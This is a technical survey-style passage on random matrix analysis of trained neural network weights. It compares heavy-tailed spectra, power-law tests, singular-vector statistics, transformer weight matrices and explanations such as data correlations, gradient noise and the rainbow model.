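For the larger networks, Martin and Mahoney fitted the upper part of each layer's spectrum with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α). They analysed 24 layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet and 82 layers of language networks built for tasks such as reading comprehension and parsing. All these networks date from 2018 or earlier. The exponent α was between 2 and 4 in more than 80 per cent of the layers, and below 6 in nearly all the others.

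A random matrix with independent but heavy-tailed entries can have a similar spectrum. Martin and Mahoney compare the last layer of AlexNet with a matrix whose entries exceed a large value u with probability falling like u^(−2.5), and the two spectra look much alike. They use this matrix of independent entries to model strongly correlated weights, and do not conclude that AlexNet's weights are themselves heavy-tailed. By Yaskov's theorem, however, the heavy tail of the model's spectrum would fade as the matrix grew.

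A fitting program will return an exponent for almost any set of positive numbers, so the exponents alone do not show that the tails are power laws. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) used the Hill estimator to test whether they are. If the density falls like λ^(−α), the share of eigenvalues above λ falls like λ^(−(α−1)). With α = 3, doubling λ divides that share by four anywhere in the tail. Plotted against λ on logarithmic axes, the share is a straight line, and the Hill estimator measures its slope. Thamm and colleagues computed the slope from about 20 neighbouring eigenvalues at a time and plotted it along the tail; for a power law, the plot would be flat.

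They examined one layer from each of four networks and found no convincing flat region in three of them. In the fourth, from the image classifier VGG19, the slope was about 1 among the moderately large eigenvalues and about 2 among the largest, so no single exponent describes the tail.

They also compared each fit with 2,500 synthetic samples drawn from the fitted power law. The resulting p-value is the probability that a true power law would fit at least as badly as the real spectrum does. Six of the layers they tested also appear in Martin and Mahoney's survey:

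| Layer | Fitted exponent α | p-value | Verdict of Thamm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first dense | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Power law rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Power law rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense | 3.02 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense | 2.27 | 0.0011 | Power law rejected |
| VGG19, second dense | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Power law rejected |
| VGG19, third dense | 2.07 | 0.059 | Rejected in favour of a truncated power law |

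With two layers from smaller networks included, Thamm and colleagues rejected the power law for six of eight layers. The two studies disagree because they tested different things, not because they fitted the exponents differently, since the exponents in the table match to two decimal places. Martin and Mahoney compared several candidate distributions, and the best fit in every case was a power law or a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the far end. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fitted well, and the best of several candidates can still fit badly.

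However, a test on thousands of eigenvalues can reject a law because of small departures from it. In the first dense layer of AlexNet, the fitted and observed cumulative distributions differ by at most about 0.05. Both groups agree that the tails are heavy. Thamm and colleagues accept the exponent as a rough way to compare spectra, but they doubt that it is a real property of the tail or that trained weights behave like a heavy-tailed random matrix.

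### Spacings and singular vectors

The same study tested whether the singular values and vectors of trained layers look random in finer detail. Its main example is again a 512 by 512 layer from a three-hidden-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The results are closer to what independent weights would give than the overall spectra suggest.

The first test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Singular values are denser in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so Thamm and colleagues first rescale them to make the average gap 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. In a random matrix, neighbouring values rarely lie very close together. A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix shows why. If a and d are its diagonal entries and b is the entry off the diagonal, the gap between its eigenvalues is

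√((a − d)² + 4b²)

The gap can be small only if a − d and b are both small, which is an unlikely coincidence. For Gaussian entries, with twice the variance on the diagonal, the gap s then has the density

P(s) = (πs/2) e^(−πs²/4)

once it is scaled to an average of 1. This formula, the Wigner surmise, is also very accurate for large matrices. It puts about 0.8 per cent of gaps below a tenth of the average. If the values fell independently along a line, the figure would be 9.5 per cent.

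The gaps in the trained layer agreed with the Wigner surmise, as did those in every other layer the researchers tested, including the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers also counted how many unfolded values fell in longer intervals. For an interval that holds 10 values on average, the variance of this count is about 0.9 in a random matrix, compared with 10 for independently placed values. The variance in the trained layers was close to the random-matrix prediction.

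The Porter-Thomas test checks whether the entries of each singular vector look like those of a random unit vector, which in M dimensions are approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√M. Most vectors in the 512 by 512 layer passed, and only those with the largest singular values clearly failed. The pattern was similar in AlexNet and VGG19. A convolutional layer in a smaller network also showed departures among the smallest singular values, but it had only 300 singular values, so the statistics were less reliable.

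Thamm and colleagues conclude that most of each weight matrix is still random after training, and that the learned information may be concentrated in the largest singular values and their vectors. The spacing test supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because unfolding removes the overall shape of the spectrum before the comparison. For example, if we replace a random 512 by 512 matrix W with WWᵀW, the singular vectors stay the same and the singular values are cubed. The new matrix's entries are no longer independent, its spectrum no longer follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, and its stable rank is about 40 instead of 128. But cubing keeps the singular values in the same order, and unfolding depends only on the expected share of values below each one, so the unfolded gaps are exactly the same.

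Neighbouring singular values tend not to lie very close together, and training can redistribute strength among the directions without disturbing that spacing. The local statistics can therefore look random even when the overall spectrum does not. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, also reports local random-matrix statistics in the Hessians (tables of second derivatives of the loss) of real networks, whose overall spectra do not have the semicircular shape of the standard random model.

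The Porter-Thomas test gives more information about individual directions, but a learned vector can pass it if its entries happen to look Gaussian. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network trained to imitate another network with random weights. A perfect copy would pass every test, although all of its weights would be learned. They argue that the tests work well for image classifiers because the rules these networks learn can be stored in a low-rank matrix added to the random initial weights. They leave open how far this extends to other tasks.

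### What a random-looking layer can hide

Thamm and colleagues also compared lazy training, in which the weights barely move, with feature learning. They controlled which occurred by multiplying the network's final outputs by a constant and adjusting the loss to match. When the constant is large, small weight changes have large effects.

| Training | Spectrum of the second hidden layer | Test accuracy |
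|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Almost unchanged from the start | 50.4% |
| Typical | Random bulk with some outliers | 55.2% |
| Strong feature learning | More outliers | 52.7% |

The lazy layer passed all the tests, yet it had learned something useful. Restoring its starting weights reduced the network's accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. The change made by training was too small to show against the random part of the matrix, much like the component with θ² = 0.4 in the 400 by 100 example. It became visible when the researchers subtracted the starting weights. The difference had structured singular vectors at its largest singular values and a random-looking remainder. This method requires the starting weights, which are often unavailable for published models.

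The network with the most outliers was not the most accurate, so at least in this small experiment, a larger departure from the random law did not mean better performance. This is a reason for caution about Martin and Mahoney's view that the best-trained networks have the heaviest tails.

### Transformers, by type of matrix

Most of the networks in these two studies are image classifiers with large dense layers. A transformer block instead contains several kinds of weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others. The value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the attention-output matrix maps the result back into the main stream of activations. The feedforward part that follows has an up-projection to more dimensions and a down-projection back.

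Staats and colleagues compared these matrices in BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In all three language models, the query matrices deviated strongly from the Marchenko-Pastur law, with many outliers above the upper edge. The attention-output matrices followed the law much more closely. In the tenth block of Pythia, the attention-output spectrum lay entirely within the predicted edges, while the query, key and value matrices all had large outliers.

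Martin and Mahoney wrote in 2021 that random-like spectra were almost non-existent in state-of-the-art vision and language models. The attention-output matrices are a sizeable exception, since every block contains one. Staats and colleagues fitted the random law using each matrix's own variance because weight decay had shrunk some matrices considerably. The attention-output matrices therefore match the law in the shape of their spectra, but they may have moved far from their starting weights. Staats and colleagues interpret the difference between matrix types as stronger feature learning in the query matrices. That is plausible, but the lazy network showed that a network can learn and still have a spectrum close to the random law.

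The spectra also vary with depth and training time. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2. Staats and colleagues suggest that blocks nearer the output receive stronger gradients. The value matrix of block 20 developed its strong outliers late, between 50,000 and 143,000 training steps.

Some transformer matrices also have outliers at the lower end of the spectrum. Singular values fall below the lower Marchenko-Pastur edge in BERT's block 10 up-projection, in Pythia's up- and down-projections, and in Llama's up-projection, gate, key and value matrices. None of these matrices is square, so their lower edges are above zero. The trained layer amplifies the directions below the edge less than a random matrix would, and a search for large eigenvalues alone would miss them.

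### When the spectrum settles

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the singular values of GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters during pretraining. They divided each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, which gives the shares used to define the effective rank. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these shares changed quickly for about the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to about 4. The change per step then dropped from a peak near 0.01 to about 0.0001, and the loss began a long, slow decline.

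The weights continued to change long after the shares had settled, so the singular vectors must have kept turning while the singular values stayed in nearly the same proportions. The pattern appeared with several learning-rate schedules and levels of weight decay, and with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result for a one-layer transformer, assuming the weight matrices keep growing and the gradients stay bounded. Each step then changes the matrix by a smaller and smaller fraction of its size, and the change in the shares is at most proportional to the learning rate divided by that size. But the same reasoning also limits the relative change in the weights, so it does not explain why the singular values settle first.

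The early settling is partly an effect of the measure used, the cosine similarity between the singular values at each step and the final ones. Two lists of positive numbers in descending order tend to score high unless one is far more uneven than the other. For example, the singular values of a random square matrix score 0.85 against a list of equal values. Comparing the entries of two unrelated weight matrices instead gives a score of about zero.

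Cosine similarity is also insensitive to a few outliers, so it can stay high while the stable rank falls. Doubling the ten largest singular values of a random 1,024 by 1,024 matrix lowers its stable rank from about 256 to about 72, but the new spectrum still has a similarity of 0.98 with the old one. The two findings on language models are therefore compatible, because most of the spectrum can settle early while a few outliers, like those in Pythia's value matrix, continue to grow.

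### Where the independent-entry model is good enough

The Marchenko-Pastur law can describe trained weights poorly and still give the right answer to some questions. Zhu, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Neural Spectral Capacity*, use it to choose between network architectures. They treat each weight matrix as a noisy communication channel and score it by

ψ(W) = ln(1 + ν₁²) + ln(1 + ν₂²) + … + ln(1 + ν_M²)

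which is proportional to the amount of information that the channel can carry. For independent entries, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives this sum from the dimensions of the matrix and the variance of its starting weights. Adding the scores of all the matrices gives a score for an architecture, without building or training the network.

Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on a trained LLaMA-7B network from which many smaller subnetworks can be extracted. They scored 129 of these subnetworks with the formula and again with the true singular values. Both methods ranked the subnetworks in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1.0000. Subnetworks chosen with the formula fell short of the best achievable score by 0.039 per cent on average, and the formula took 720 times less computation.

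The agreement is less surprising given that the score adds up contributions from all the singular values and uses a logarithm, which limits the effect of the largest ones. For the earlier 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, with entries of variance 1/1,024, doubling the ten largest singular values reduces the stable rank by almost three quarters but raises ψ by only about 2 per cent. The dimensions of the matrices, which differ between subnetworks and are known exactly, have a much larger effect.

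But the score measures more than the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of architectures from FlexiBERT, a benchmark of small language models, whose parameter counts differed by less than 10 per cent. The rank correlation with trained performance was 0.505 for their score and 0.082 for the number of parameters. They also tested ten GPT-2 architectures and found that ψ rose throughout training while their ranking by ψ stayed the same. They had chosen the ten to cover a range of sizes, which makes a stable ranking easier to obtain.

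The Marchenko-Pastur formula would fail for a layer that had lost most of its rank. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a 4096 by 11,008 layer from LLaMA-7B has a ψ of about 3,174, and keeping only its largest singular value reduces ψ to about 2.5. The formula uses only the dimensions and the starting variance, so it would give both matrices the same score.

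## Does a heavy-tailed spectrum prove that weights copied the data's correlations?

Many large trained layers have heavy-tailed spectra that the Marchenko-Pastur law does not fit. A common explanation is that the weights have taken on the correlations in the training data. Written out, the argument is:

1. Trained layers have heavy-tailed spectra.
2. Strongly correlated systems have heavy-tailed spectra.
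3. So the weights of trained layers are strongly correlated.
4. The training data are strongly correlated too, so the weights got their correlations from the data.

Thamm and colleagues dispute that the tails are power laws, but they agree that the tails are heavy, which is enough for the argument's first step. The later steps are less certain because something other than correlation might produce a heavy tail, and the weights' correlations might come from the target or the training method instead of the inputs.

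### Heavy tails and correlations can occur separately

Some correlated physical systems have power-law spectra. *Spectral Density Scaling of Fluctuating Interfaces* (2012) examines a table of heights of a fluctuating surface. The heights have no power-law tail, but the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix do, and the paper suggests long-range correlation as the cause.

Strong correlation doesn't always produce a heavy tail. Suppose that in a 400 by 100 Gaussian layer, every pair of a neuron's incoming weights has correlation 0.5. The weight covariance then has one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5, so the spectrum is a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with one large outlier. A heavy tail needs directions of many different strengths. Even then, the tail may not follow a single power law. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023) finds one exponent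 in turbulence data but several in data from chaotic systems.

Heavy tails can also occur without correlation, as in Martin and Mahoney's model of trained weights, whose entries are independent but heavy-tailed. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) explains that statistical physicists often use heavy-tailed distributions to model strongly correlated systems. But if independent entries can produce the same kind of spectrum as correlated weights, we can't tell from the spectrum alone which of the two a trained layer has.

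The largest individual weights can help show whether a heavy-tailed spectrum comes from correlations or from heavy-tailed entries. Martin and Mahoney's random counterpart of AlexNet's last layer is a 4096 by 1000 matrix with heavy-tailed entries, and its largest entry would typically be about 200 times the root-mean-square entry. If the entries were Gaussian, the ratio would be about five.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) cites surveys in which the eigenvalues of large trained networks are heavy-tailed but the entries are not. If that is right, the independent model fails for those networks, because by Yaskov's theorem independent draws from one light-tailed distribution would give a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum. The weights must then either depend on one another or have unequal variances.

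### The shuffling test

Randomly shuffling the entries of a trained weight matrix separates the effect of their values from the effect of their arrangement. The shuffle keeps every value, including any extreme ones, but removes the correlations. If the heavy tail disappears when the spectrum is recomputed, it depended on how training had arranged the weights. If large eigenvalues remain, the weights' values are enough to produce them.

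Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, applied this test throughout an unusually long training run. Grokking is a network's improvement on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Accuracy on new digits peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this a collapse to chance, although chance for ten digits is 10 per cent.

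| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps (peak accuracy) | 10 million steps (after the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted density exponent, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Fitted density exponent, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Outliers after shuffling, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Outliers after shuffling, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figures are averages over several runs. At peak accuracy the trained spectra had heavy tails, but after the first layer's weights were shuffled, a statistical test found no discrepancy between their spectrum and the Marchenko-Pastur law. The tail at that stage therefore came from how the weights were arranged. This is good evidence that the weights of this network were not independent draws from a single distribution.

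After the collapse, some outliers remained after shuffling. The same happened in a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a prime, whose accuracy on new sums fell from 97 to 68 per cent. With weight decay, the digit network had fewer of these outliers and lost much less accuracy.

Prakash and Martin prove that a single very large weight is enough to produce such an outlier. In a layer with unit-variance weights, one entry above √N(1 + 1/√Q) is enough, which is 30 for the 400 by 100 layer. They treat this as the exact threshold for an outlier, but it is only a sufficient condition. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula gives a threshold of about 14 for the same layer. The first layer of the collapsed digit network contained a weight of −14.78, about 90 times the standard deviation of its starting weights, so it probably passed either threshold easily.

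Their conclusion gives a different cause, a large shift in the average of the weights. This could also survive shuffling, because adding the same number to every entry adds a rank-one matrix that no shuffle can change. In the 400 by 100 layer, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the largest eigenvalue from 2.25 to 2.50. But a shifted average produces only one outlier, and the collapsed first layer averaged between seven and eight. The extreme weight of −14.78 also changes the average of the layer's 156,800 weights by less than 0.0001. A handful of extreme weights is therefore the better explanation for the first layer. Subtracting the average before shuffling would show whether a shift caused the outliers.

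The test is also limited in the other direction, because a tail that disappears on shuffling doesn't have to come from correlation. In an earlier example, a layer with correlated pairs of weights had the same spectrum as a layer with uncorrelated weights of unequal variance. Shuffling all the weights together gives both layers the same Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, so it can't distinguish them. Shuffling each column separately could, because it keeps the variance of the weights on each input. The spectrum would then change only for the layer with correlated pairs.

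### Do the exponents agree?

Correlated weights might not have copied the data's correlations, but Batterman and Woodward argue that they did. They quote Martin and Mahoney's remark that weight matrices "'learn' the correlations in the data", connect it with power laws in image datasets, and say that the exponents from the two sets of measurements agree.

Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, measured these power laws in five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, the i-th eigenvalue of the pixel covariance fell as i^(−1−α), with 0 < α ≤ 1/2. When they added increasing noise to a dataset of clothing images, α dropped from about 1/4 to −1, the value for uncorrelated pixels, at which the power law disappears.

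This α is not the exponent that Martin and Mahoney fitted. Theirs describes the density of eigenvalues at a given size, whereas Levi and Oz's describes how the eigenvalues fall with their position in the list, so one of them has to be converted before comparing. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is

λᵢ = c i^(−s), with s = 1 + α

The number of eigenvalues above some value λ is then (c/λ)^(1/s). The density is the rate at which this number changes with λ, so it falls like λ^(−1−1/s). The density exponent is therefore

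1 + 1/(1 + α)

| Spectrum | Fall with position i | Density exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Image data, α = 1/2 | i^(−1.5) | 1.67 |
| Image data, α = 1/4 | i^(−1.25) | 1.80 |
| Limit α = 0 | i^(−1) | 2.00 |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | i^(−0.80) | 2.25 |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | i^(−0.50) | 3.02 |

The image data have density exponents between about 1.67 and 2. More than 80 per cent of the layers in Martin and Mahoney's survey have exponents between 2 and 4. These ranges overlap only at 2, so the weight spectra have lighter tails than the data, and the claim that the exponents agree is wrong for most of these layers.

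The comparison would be uncertain even if the numbers had matched. Levi and Oz leave out roughly the ten largest eigenvalues, while Martin and Mahoney fit the upper end of the spectrum. AlexNet's dense layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers rather than pixels, and the covariance of those outputs can be quite different from that of the images.

The digit network avoids the second problem, because its first layer does receive pixels. Its training images never changed, but its fitted exponent fell from 5.0 to 3.6 and then to 0.9. It must have passed through the range of the image data at some point, so a match at one moment would say little. (The last value is hard to interpret, since Prakash and Martin warn that surviving outliers can distort the fit.)

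Hodgkinson and colleagues raise a related objection. Combining a light-tailed random matrix with a covariance whose eigenvalues follow a power law produces a matrix with the covariance's exponent. If the data were the only source of the heavy tails, different architectures trained on the same dataset should therefore have similar exponents, but measurements show that they do not. This rules out a simple copy of the pixel covariance. It is weaker evidence against the idea that each layer reflects the covariance of its own inputs, because different architectures give their later layers different inputs. In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, however, the spectrum went from random-like to heavy-tailed even though the data and architecture stayed fixed.

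The data's correlations could still cause those in the weights. Even then, there is no general reason to expect the weights and activations to have the same exponent. In the linear layer with small starting weights, the weight covariance early in training is proportional to Σ², where Σ is the activation covariance. If Σ has eigenvalues i^(−1.25), its density exponent is 1.8, while that of the weight covariance is 1.4. A weight covariance proportional to the square root of Σ would have an exponent of 2.6, well within the range that Martin and Mahoney found.

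Depth can flatten a spectrum in this way. In Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, each layer ends up with the square root of a mode's strength, whereas a single layer would need the full strength. Each layer's singular values therefore fall more slowly than those of the input-output correlation that the network learns. So the heavy tails may well come from the data, but we can't prove that from their exponents.

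The power laws in the datasets are also not evidence that classifying the images requires statistics beyond means and covariances. Batterman and Woodward infer this because they describe the power laws as non-Gaussian. Their conclusion may be true of the images, but Levi and Oz reproduced the power laws with purely Gaussian data. In their formula, the covariance matrix of this synthetic data is diagonal, with unequal variances and no correlations between features. We know that neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated because we can compare the pixels directly.

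### Random matrices with dependent entries

Since independent heavy-tailed entries are a poor description of most trained layers, it would be better to have a random-matrix model that gives heavy-tailed spectra without them. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose one based on how strongly eigenvalues repel each other. In an ordinary random matrix, close pairs are rare because the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for each pair. Their model replaces it with

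|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/M)

where M is the number of eigenvalues. When κ grows without limit, the spectrum returns to the Marchenko-Pastur law. When κ stays fixed as the matrix grows, the repulsion is weak and the eigenvalues can spread out into a tail. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff. This is close to the truncated power laws that fitted some of Martin and Mahoney's layers best.

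In this model, κ measures how freely the eigenvectors can vary. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix divided into 10 by 10 blocks, κ is 1,000 if the matrix's form is unrestricted and about 9 if all blocks off the diagonal are zero. If the matrix is diagonal, its eigenvectors are fixed in advance and κ is 0. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest that training and architecture restrict the eigenvectors in a similar way. A heavy tail can also come from the data, or from training that follows the loss more closely, which the model treats as a lower temperature.

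The model was fitted to a fully connected layer of the small AlexNet after training with different batch sizes. The three types of spectrum with the lightest tails needed no finite κ, and the others were fitted with κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. These fits show that the family of curves is flexible enough to match the spectra, but they don't test whether the layer's eigenvectors were restricted.

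The gaps between singular values are a problem for this explanation. With κ = 5.5 and a few hundred eigenvalues, the power in the repulsion factor is only 0.01 or 0.02, so neighbouring eigenvalues should lie close together almost as often as independent points do. But the gaps that Thamm and colleagues measured in the heavy-tailed layers of AlexNet and VGG19 matched those of an ordinary random matrix. Hodgkinson and colleagues use their formula to approximate more complicated densities, so it could still give the right overall shape, but weak repulsion is unlikely to have caused the tails in those layers.

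A simpler model does not have this difficulty. In it, each row of W is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has power-law eigenvalues. The spectrum then has a heavy tail without needing any extreme entries, and shuffling removes the tail if the strong directions are spread over many inputs. The gaps between eigenvalues also look random, as Levi and Oz found both in real images and in synthetic Gaussian data with the same mathematical form as this model. But the model assumes this covariance, so it does not explain why training would produce one.

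*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this question for two simple kinds of network, quadratic and diagonal, in which feature learning can be analysed exactly. It derives power-law tails in the trained weights and connects them to how the error falls with more data. The regimes it finds depend on the number of examples and the strength of weight decay, so even in these simple networks the data alone doesn't determine the form of the spectrum.

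### Gradient noise and large steps

Another family of explanations starts from the randomness of training. Each gradient step uses a small batch, and different batches disagree about how steeply the loss curves. Let w be the distance of one weight from its best value, h the curvature that a batch happens to give, and η the learning rate. A step then changes w to

(1 − ηh)w + noise

Suppose h is 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability and η = 1. Apart from the noise, each step multiplies the size of w by 0.5 or 1.5. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so w does not grow forever. But occasional runs of batches with h = 2.5 make it very large. Hodgkinson and colleagues trace this mechanism to a 1973 result by Kesten. The probability that |w| exceeds a large value u falls like u^(−a), where a is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηh|^a equals 1.

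| Learning rate η | Examples per batch | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No power law |

Either lowering the learning rate by a tenth or averaging the curvature over two examples makes the tail much lighter. With half the learning rate, only the noise can enlarge w, and the power law disappears. The mechanism would therefore explain the direction of Martin and Mahoney's result, in which smaller batches gave heavier tails, without any correlation between inputs.

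Hodgkinson and colleagues object that this mechanism makes individual weights heavy-tailed, while in most trained networks only the eigenvalues are. They add that, in the form studied so far, it seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. This makes it a poor explanation for ordinary trained layers. It may fit the collapsed digit network better, since that network did develop extreme weights, and Prakash and Martin cite work on heavy-tailed gradient noise when they discuss those weights. However, they trained the network with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, so the simple formula above does not apply directly.

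Large steps can also change the spectrum without repeated noise. In Ba and colleagues' calculation, one such step produces an outlier, but only in a single direction. A heavy tail would need many such directions with a range of strengths.

Gradient noise might still produce heavy-tailed eigenvalues without extreme weights. In a linear layer trained on squared error, each step multiplies W − W*, the distance from the target matrix, by

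I − ηΣ_b

where Σ_b is the activation covariance of the batch. The same matrix acts on the incoming weights of every neuron. A run of unlucky batches could therefore stretch one input direction across the whole layer, giving a large singular value while each weight changes only modestly. Hodgkinson and colleagues leave open how to extend Kesten's analysis from individual weights to spectra. If the extension works, gradient noise and the data would not be entirely separate explanations, because the directions that the noise stretches depend on the inputs in each batch.

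## Do the learned directions match those in the data?

Exponents describe only the sizes of singular values, so comparing directions is a more direct test of whether the weights reflect correlations in the data. The right singular vectors of W (the vectors v) and the eigenvectors of the activation covariance both lie in the layer's input space. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the weights take on the correlations of their inputs, some singular vectors should line up with some eigenvectors.

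### Overlap in language models

Staats and colleagues made this comparison in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They ran ordinary text through each model and computed the covariance of the inputs to each weight matrix. For each right singular vector vₖ, they then recorded the best match among the eigenvectors fⱼ:

Oₖ = the largest value of |vₖ · fⱼ| over all j

An overlap of 1 means that the singular vector coincides with an eigenvector. In BERT's block 10, the up-projection has 768 inputs. Its overlaps exceed 0.5 where the singular values lie outside the Marchenko-Pastur range, both above and below it, and are much lower inside the range. Block 10 of the other two models follows a similar pattern:

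| Matrix | Pythia: where overlap is high | Llama 3.1: where overlap is high |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Largest singular values | Largest |
| Key and value | Largest | Both ends |
| Attention-output | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Up-projection | Both ends | Both ends |
| Gate | (no such matrix) | Both ends |
| Down-projection | Both ends | Almost nowhere |

The matrices with high overlap at both ends are not square. Staats and colleagues suggest that in such matrices, training can lower a singular value to reduce the influence of its direction relative to the others.

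Block 10 of Pythia had no overlaps at the start of training. After 1,000 updates, the directions with the largest singular values had begun to align with the activations in every type of matrix. The query, key and value matrices then gained much more overlap, while the attention-output matrix lost its overlap. In the up- and down-projections, the directions with the smallest singular values aligned only late in training. An overlap that existed earlier in training can therefore be absent from the finished model, much as the weight correlation in the two-input linear layer rose and then disappeared.

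### What chance would produce

Staats and colleagues compare against the untrained model and do not calculate the overlap expected by chance. That overlap is above zero because each singular vector is compared with hundreds of eigenvectors and only the best match counts. A random unit vector in n dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√n with any one fixed direction. With 768 dimensions that is 0.036, but the best of 768 matches is typically about 0.12. With Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the best match is typically about 0.06. The highest overlap across all 768 singular vectors in the BERT layer would usually be only about 0.18 by chance.

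Overlaps above 0.5 are therefore not a coincidence. But at an overlap of 0.5, three quarters of a singular vector's squared length lies along other eigenvectors.

Low overlap inside the random range is harder to interpret. If a learned direction is too weak to produce an outlier, like the one with θ² = 0.4 in the 400 by 100 example, the top singular vector doesn't align with it either. The attention-output matrices could therefore contain weak directions learned from the data and still show neither outliers nor overlap.

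The measure also doesn't record which eigenvector gave the best match. If weights inherit correlations as the linear layer did early in training, large singular values should correspond to high-variance directions. But a singular vector that matches one of the lowest-variance directions would score just as well.

A high overlap can occur without correlation. If one uncorrelated input has a much larger variance than the others, and the weights on it are also unusually large, the leading eigenvector and the leading singular vector both point along that input. Shuffling each column of W separately would again distinguish this case from one with correlated weights.

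### The rainbow model

Guth and colleagues go further and propose a full statistical description of trained weights, which they call the rainbow model. In the first layer, each neuron's incoming weights are an independent draw from one distribution with a learned weight covariance C. In the Gaussian version,

W = G C^(1/2)

where the entries of G are independent and have variance 1. Multiplying by C^(1/2) mixes the weights within each row, which makes them correlated, but it doesn't mix different rows.

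Two networks drawn in this way have different neurons, so they give different activations for the same image. However, the inner product between the activations for two images is a sum over neurons, and when divided by the layer's width, it approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so wide networks compute nearly the same features in rotated coordinates.

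The next layer has to undo this rotation. If its neurons should respond to the direction (1, 0) in one network, and the activations of a second network are rotated so that the same feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), the second network's weights must follow. The weight covariance of each later layer is therefore

Aᵀ C A

where C is the covariance that all the networks share and A is the rotation for this particular network. Given the earlier layers, the neurons in a layer are independent of one another, and the layers depend on each other only through these rotations. Guth and colleagues prove that networks built like this all approach the same function as their layers widen.

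Experiments on trained networks have tested part of this account. When image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, their activations, once rotated to align with each other, were more alike in wider networks. This held in every layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, most layers behaved the same way, but in the last few layers the difference between networks was still about as large as the activations themselves at the greatest width tested.

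### Drawing new weights

If the covariances capture what a network has learned, new random weights with the same covariances should work almost as well. Guth and colleagues tested this with scattering networks. These networks process the spatial pattern of an image with fixed wavelet filters and learn only how to combine the channels, which are the separate feature maps in each layer. Guth and colleagues estimated the covariances from one trained network with seven hidden layers, then drew new weights one layer at a time. Before drawing each layer, they calculated the rotation that aligned the new network's activations with those of the trained network.

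| Network at the largest width | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| All weights drawn from the covariances, final classifier rotated to match | 85% |
| Same, with the final classifier retrained | 89% |

The network keeps most of its accuracy even though the procedure replaces every individual weight in the hidden layers. Guth and colleagues compare these figures with methods built on fixed convolutional features, most of which score below 83 per cent. But they cite one method with no learned features that reaches 90 per cent, so high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require learned covariances. The comparison with the trained network is more informative because it uses the same architecture.

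The result depends on that architecture. Narrower networks lost more accuracy when their weights were redrawn, and the Gaussian version was inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at practical widths. Ordinary convolutional networks also learn spatial filters that respond to particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian distribution cannot produce. The experiment doesn't show that one could redraw the weights of a language model.

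### Independent neurons with dependent weights

In the rainbow model, the weights in each row of a weight matrix, which are one neuron's incoming weights, depend on each other but not on the weights in other rows. If two weights in a row have correlation 0.5, knowing one reduces the variance of the other by a quarter, while knowing another neuron's weights doesn't reduce it. The spectrum of a layer's weight matrix can therefore depart strongly from the Marchenko-Pastur law even though its neurons are independent.

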